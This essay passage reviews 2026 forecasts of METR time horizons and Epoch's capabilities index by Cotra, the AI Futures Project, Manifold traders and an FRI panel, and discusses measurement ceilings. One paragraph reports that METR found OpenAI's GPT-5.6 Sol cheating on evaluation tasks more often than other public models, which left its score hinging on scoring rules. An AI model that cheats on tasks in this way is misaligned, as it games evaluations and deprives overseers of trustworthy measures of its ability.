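A trader on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a market that copies the survey's question, explained how to calculate the doubling time. The calculation uses only models that set a new record when they came out, in the twelve months up to the latest record. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates, then divides ln 2 by the slope. If METR had published nothing after Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the line would have been fitted to seven models and the doubling time would have been 3.7 months.

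A question answered with a fitted line depends less on one lucky result than a question about the year's highest score does. But the answer still depends on which models fall inside the twelve months, and another trader pointed out that the best result from late 2025 would matter a lot.

Most of the other rules, including the limits on repeated attempts and cost, carry over from 2025. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project makes the final decision and can include a model that came out in 2026 even if METR measured it only after the year ended.

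By March 2026, the market's 63 traders gave an 18% chance to a doubling time under 3 months and a 29% chance to one of 4.5 months or more. If the probability is spread evenly within each range, the median was about 3.9 months and the quartiles were about 3.2 and 4.8 months.

### How did Cotra revise her forecasts?

Cotra had reason to be careful about benchmarks, because she judged her own benchmark forecasts in the AI 2025 survey somewhat too bullish. She came third in the survey, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. She answered on 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3, and still overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her forecast of AI companies' revenue was far too low.

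On 14 January 2026, she published forecasts for the end of the year. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon was 24 hours, and her 20th percentile was 15 hours. Her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately, probably about 40 hours. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, set by Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours by December, but she raised her median to 24 because recent progress might have been faster than that trend.

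Her median forecast for the ECI was 169. The best score at the time was 154, from Gemini 3 Pro, and the index had been growing by 15.5 points a year, so her forecast almost exactly continued the trend.

Cotra recalls in *Hurtling through 2026* that by early March her time-horizon forecast already seemed clearly too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. That increase amounted to more than half the doublings she had expected between Opus 4.5 and the end of 2026.

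She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than the range between her own 20th and 80th percentiles. She gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take one person weeks or months, though the software had flaws.

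Cotra concluded that AI agents would probably not still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress. She guessed that the true horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Going from 12 to 100 hours by then requires a doubling time of about three and a half months, which is fast but well within the range that Manifold's traders thought likely. The revision seems reasonable, although 19 tasks are not many more than the 15 Hard problems behind the LiveCodeBench Pro forecast, and METR had often estimated how long the longest tasks would take humans.

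In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. This is above Cotra's 20th percentile, but we can't tell from it whether her median of 24 hours was too low. Mythos Preview came out about four and a half months after Opus 4.5, so the horizon doubled at least once every 2.8 months between the two. Manifold's traders had given a doubling time under 3 months an 18% chance. But the 2.8-month figure is based on only two models over a short period, whereas the official calculation uses a full year.

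Her index forecast is easier to check. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, so with almost four months left in the year, the index had risen 13 of the 15 points she expected. If it keeps growing at the earlier rate, it will finish the year at about 172, slightly above her median.

Cotra had also forecast ten concrete achievements, such as beating a video game or planning a wedding. She gave five of them about an 80% chance and the other five about 20%. When she reviewed the forecasts in August, she estimated that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics and roughly on track in logistics. Forecasts like these have no maximum score, but deciding whether they came true takes a lot of judgement. She had given a 20% chance to an AI writing a publishable mathematics paper, and by August AI systems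 had proved enough new results that she thought they had beaten the forecast "in spirit". Other people objected that the systems couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper. She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

### What did other forecasters change?

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in the same direction and for similar reasons. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. They cite a faster trend on METR's new task suite, strong results from the latest models, and further analysis of the older data.

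These differences look small but add up quickly. The table starts from about 5 hours 20 minutes, the horizon of Opus 4.5 on METR's new suite, and applies each doubling time for one year:

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (trend since 2019, as estimated in 2025) | 3.3 times | 18 hours |
| 5.5 months (AI Futures Project's earlier estimate) | 4.5 times | 24 hours |
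| 4.5 months (Lifland) | 6.3 times | 34 hours |
| 4 months (Kokotajlo) | 8 times | 43 hours |
| 3 months | 16 times | 85 hours |

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the doubling time to forecast when AI will automate programming, which they define as when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because the trend was faster. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he reduced the 80% time horizon he thought automating programming would require from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

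The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was more cautious. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts, made between 20 April and 11 May 2026, of the longest 80% time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

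On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, already above the public's median forecast. The expert median was 18 minutes higher than METR's figure, but at a doubling time of four months, the horizon would grow by that much in about 16 days. METR's tracker listed no newer model in early September, so a model may have passed the expert median without appearing there.

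As with the APPS forecasts, some of the information needed for a better answer was already available. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview and its record SWE-bench Verified score about two weeks before the survey opened. METR had not yet published a time horizon for the model, but panellists could have expected one well above 1.5 hours.

The experts' longer-term forecast is hard to reconcile with their short-term one. Their forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, the 80% horizon would reach 8 hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert thought this would take until 2030. Some experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, but it seems more likely that many answered the two questions separately, without checking that their answers were consistent. The median superforecaster's date for the same threshold was 2028, much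 closer to the trend.

### Did the new measures escape the ceiling?

The time horizon has no ceiling in principle, but METR can only measure it with the tasks it has. METR said in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, and that it needed much longer ones. Since May, its tracker has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Once a model solves nearly all the tasks, the point where its success curve crosses 50% depends on a few failures.

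Every projection in the table above puts the horizon beyond 16 hours by the end of the year, including the one for the old seven-month trend. So even forecasters who expected no acceleration should have known in January that the existing suite probably couldn't settle their forecasts. Some people at METR did foresee the problem. In a rough poll of about a dozen staff, respondents gave, on average, only about a 60% chance that a question about the horizon at the end of 2026 would have an unambiguous answer.

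The 80% horizon is less affected by this, because a model reaches its 80% point on much shorter tasks, and METR has many more of those. For Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon was at most about a fifth of the 50% horizon. The institute's panel therefore had a question that METR could still answer in May.

An imprecise measurement can also be enough to show that a forecast was too low. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* concerns problems that a model must answer without first writing out its reasoning, or "chain of thought" (CoT). A forecast based on data up to April 2026 gave a median time horizon of 7 minutes for 2028. GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated the tasks in September 2026, so its horizon could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour, but that whole range is above the forecast median.

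Forecasters using the new measure still face disagreements about what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The difference is at least four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

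For the AI 2026 question, the decision about how to score attempts in which the model cheated could matter more than everything else. If Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours, it did not beat Mythos Preview and would not enter the calculation. If it is 270 hours, the horizon would have doubled every five or six weeks since Opus 4.5. The survey's ban on unfair advantages over people seems to favour the lower figure. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting all those attempts as failures may underestimate its ability.

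Replacing the tasks creates another difficulty because it changes old models' scores. Four days after the AI 2026 survey closed, METR introduced a new suite, which changed the starting points of the trend that respondents had forecast. METR (2026) reports that the new suite raised its estimates for GPT-5 by 55% and for Opus 4.5 by 11%, and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The long-run trend became steeper, but estimated growth from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 became slower because GPT-5's estimate rose more.

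METR published a further update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title describes the forecasters' difficulty well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR had the models design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

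Under the survey's rules, Lifland can use a new suite if it is a clear successor in which tasks of a given length are about as hard as before. Longer tasks of the same kind would meet this condition, but open-ended ones might not, because a model could fail a four-hour task that needs judgement while easily completing a four-hour programming task. Lifland may have to decide which of METR's new results continue the old series, and he has a small stake in the answer because he has published an estimate of 4.5 months.

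Even with a perfect task suite, doubling the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30, while difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the easy stretch will exaggerate how fast the horizon should grow later. This is less of a problem for trends fitted only to models from late 2025 onwards, which were already well past that stretch.

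The ECI has caused fewer visible problems, but its growth rate depends on which models one includes. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation that used Anthropic's own version of the index. According to the investigation, Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate hadn't changed, apart from a jump with Mythos.

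Cotra's forecast of 169 could therefore be close to right for public models but too low for the models companies keep private. A question about private models would be hard to settle. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Are time horizons the right thing to forecast?

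Cotra doubts that time horizons work as a measure for very long tasks. A one-hour debugging task is hard to split up because each step depends on the last, but a project that would take one person a year usually divides into smaller pieces that a team can do in parallel. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, so if most year-long software projects are collections of shorter ones, there may be few tasks that are genuinely that long. A model that could reliably do two weeks' work might then handle much larger projects, and its measured horizon could jump from weeks to years without a comparable jump in ability. She expects that splitting projects up won't fully work, because somebody still has to divide the project well and keep all of it in mind.

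Ramez Naam makes nearly the opposite criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He cites OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. In that data, the length of task that AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. But four months is about one doubling on the current trend, and employees choose which tasks to give to AI, so a change in what they try could hide an improvement in the models. Naam's evidence is a good reason not to treat a forecast of METR's measure as a forecast of useful work, but it doesn't show that forecasts of the measure itself were too high.

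Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project stopped basing its forecasts mainly on time horizons and gave more weight to uplift, or how much AI speeds up programmers. It had found no agreed horizon at which programming would count as automated, and people disagreed about whether the trend in horizons would speed up. The uplift method extrapolates the speed-up minus one, so that no benefit from AI counts as zero. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies about twice as fast, that the speed-up minus one was doubling every five months, and that automation would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times. On those estimates, going from 1 to 19 would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

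The new target is clearer, but the starting point is much less certain. Kokotajlo treated a speed-up of 1.04 times, from a METR study of programmers, as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of 4 times in April 2026. By the autumn, according to The Indian Express, those using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Yet METR estimated that Anthropic's overall progress had accelerated by only about a factor of two.
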